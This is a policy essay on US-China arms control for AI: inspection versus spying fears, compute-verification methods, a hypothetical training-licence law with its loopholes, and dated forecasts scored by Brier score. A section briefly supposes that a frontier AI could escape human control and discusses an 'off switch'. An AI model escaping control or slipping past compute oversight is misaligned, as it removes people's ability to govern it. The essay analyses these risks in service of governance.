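Narrow limits on military AI could still come early. *AI and Arms Control* argues that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that bans on particular uses may be possible, and cites the successful ban on blinding lasers. The most likely limit is perhaps a binding promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, since Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in 2024.

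This prediction has about an 85% chance of being right. It would be wrong if the United States and China accepted binding international rules for military AI before accepting any for commercial models.

### Fear of spying will limit inspection

In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, about 2.2% of its output. States rarely agree to spend less, and the usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Enough inspectors could detect almost any cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse them because whoever can confirm that a country is keeping its promises may also learn how to defeat it.

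In this model, one state could arm secretly, and another offers it better terms in their dispute if it refrains. The deal works only if monitoring detects cheating often enough to deter it, but reveals so little that the inspecting state still prefers the deal to attacking or starting an arms race.

These requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a secret weapons effort takes resources worth 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 30, so cheating brings an average gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. Compliance earns a reward of 10. A cheater loses this reward if the effort succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. If *t* is their chance of detecting it, the cheater's expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). This equals the gain of 5 when *t* is 37.5%, so inspectors need at least that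 chance of detection to deter cheating.

The deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state. Attacking is worth 40 + 20*t*, because better inspections also reveal more targets. The inspecting state will therefore keep the deal only if *t* is at most 50%, and any level between 37.5% and 50% satisfies both sides. If the information were twice as useful, attacking would be worth 40 + 40*t*. The inspecting state would then keep the deal only if *t* were at most 25%, which is below the 37.5% minimum, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

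After the Gulf War of 1991, weapons inspections in Iraq could have exposed Saddam Hussein's security arrangements. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes, but the same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

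The superpowers found two ways around the problem. Their 1972 missile agreement needed no inspectors because satellites could count silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need them, because satellites could miss mobile launchers. The United States gave up its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed access to a single production plant. A sensor there could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

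*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a compute limit. Large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are fairly easy to notice. But records that confirm a run's size could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, and where the bottlenecks are. Daley warns that the problem can reinforce itself. Countries that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubts about their compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them work out more secrets from the same records.

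Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The first three could check a run while keeping the model secret, but cheats could probably get around them until engineers have done much more work. The other three are closer to being ready, though it is unclear how well they would work.

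This prediction is about 85% likely to be right. Even Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which are in allied countries, could not agree on testing a model before its release. The prediction would be wrong if the United States and China gave each other's inspectors broad access to leading developers' data centres before anyone had shown that the equipment could protect their secrets.

### What the predictions mean for a licence to train large models

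A hypothetical US law would require a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of full speed. To get a licence, a developer would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and let inspectors check its computing records.

This rule binds only American developers, so opponents will say it helps China. Congress could extend it to anyone training on American chips, including Chinese companies that rent them abroad. That would win votes, but the terms should be the same for everyone. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

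Developers will also look for ways to stay under the limit. A company could split its training into two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so officials should count all the computing that goes into a model, including any used to generate its training data. Efficiency gains are harder to deal with. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years an unlicensed run could produce abilities that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computing for each answer, without another training run. Officials would have to lower the limit regularly and require a licence for any model that performs too well on tests of dangerous abilities, however little compute went into it.

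Washington could ask the other countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines to impose the same conditions on their customers, so that exporters don't undercut one another. If those countries refuse, they could still draft a common rule now and promise to meet within 30 days of a serious accident. The nuclear suppliers took eleven months to meet after India's test and almost four years to publish their guidelines.

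Incident reporting should begin before the rest of the rule. It slows developers very little, and the channel with China can't work without it.

The armed forces will almost certainly get an exemption, but it could cover a model only while that model is in military use. Without that limit, a company could train a model under a defence contract and then sell it without a licence. An inspector within the Defense Department could run the same safety tests in secret.

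The rule could limit what inspectors learn by letting them check how many chips ran and for how long, without giving them the code or the training data. They could run safety tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results.

Some of these changes conflict. Inspectors can't tell whether two runs belong to the same model without learning what each was for, and developers will want to hide that. A rule that hinders Chinese developers also gives Beijing less reason to share warnings. The government might have to tolerate some splitting of runs in return for inspections that companies and foreign governments will accept.

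### Whether fear of losing control could bring early limits

Some researchers think the rivals could agree on strict limits much sooner than nuclear history suggests. They argue that a country whose AI escaped human control would lose along with everyone else, so both rivals would have reason to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to halt frontier development, even if they don't yet agree that a halt is necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty. The draft includes a promise, borrowed from the 1972 missile defence treaty, not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other means of monitoring.

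This view has some historical support. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, an idea that would normally have seemed extreme. Domestic upheaval can also create openings, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The United States may be entering an uncertain period after the Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

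Agreeing on a limit is difficult because it takes a greater fear of disaster to persuade the leader than the follower. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing it or causing a disaster is worth 0, and an agreed limit is worth 0.6 to each side. A state with a 20% chance of winning prefers the limit however safe the technology is. A state with an 80% chance prefers it only if it thinks the winner has more than a 25% chance of losing control of its AI, since at 25% racing is also worth 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75).

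Both presidents' public positions fit this pattern. At Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions don't prove that either president reasons this way, but they suggest that early limits depend mainly on whether Washington becomes frightened. An accident that both governments could examine for themselves would probably frighten Washington more than any argument would.

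The two countries have perhaps a 15% chance of agreeing to a binding limit by the end of 2031. That is high enough to justify working on verification now. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before a treaty adopted their ideas.

### Checks for 2027 and how to score them

The predictions are easier to test as forecasts with dates. These probabilities are also judgments:

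| By | Forecast | What it tests | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the six American companies' internal controls appear on time | Speed of rules for domestic developers | 50% |
| 17 February 2027 | The chip rule's deadline for existing data centres takes effect without delay | Speed of rules that hinder a rival | 75% |
| 30 June 2027 | Both governments confirm that the AI incident channel is working | Warnings before limits | 55% |
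| 31 December 2027 | Washington closes another gap in the chip rule | Movement to what a rule leaves out | 65% |
| 31 December 2027 | An American or Chinese export deal openly requires safety testing or incident reporting | Weak conditions among exporters | 10% |
| 31 December 2027 | The United States and China agree on a binding limit on AI training or abilities | Early limits | 3% |
| 31 December 2027 | The EU ends the military exemption in its AI Act | Military exemptions | 2% |
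| 31 December 2027 | The United States and China admit each other's inspectors to a leading developer's data centre | Fear of spying | 2% |

If the standards appeared on time and the chip deadline slipped, that would be evidence against the prediction that rules move faster when they hinder a rival. The trade truce provides another test because it runs only until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses but the incident channel survives, AI warnings may be as durable as the annual meetings of the American and Soviet navies.

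The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 75% forecast will score (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the chip deadline holds and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it slips. Someone who answers 50% to every question will average 0.25. If all the probabilities in the table are right, their average score should be about 0.13.

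This method rewards honesty, since lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes something is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

A good average score can be misleading, however, because anyone who expects nothing to change will do well on the three least likely events. Forecasts of those events are more useful for comparing people who disagree. For example, someone who thinks shared fear will produce early limits might put the chance of a binding limit in 2027 at 30%. If there is no limit, that forecast scores 0.09 and the 3% forecast scores 0.0009. If there is one, they score 0.49 and 0.94.

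Eight forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck, especially since a collapse in relations between Washington and Beijing would affect several at once. Forecasters should repeat the exercise every year and agree beforehand on the exact wording and who will judge the results. Otherwise, someone who predicted a binding limit may count a vague joint statement as one.
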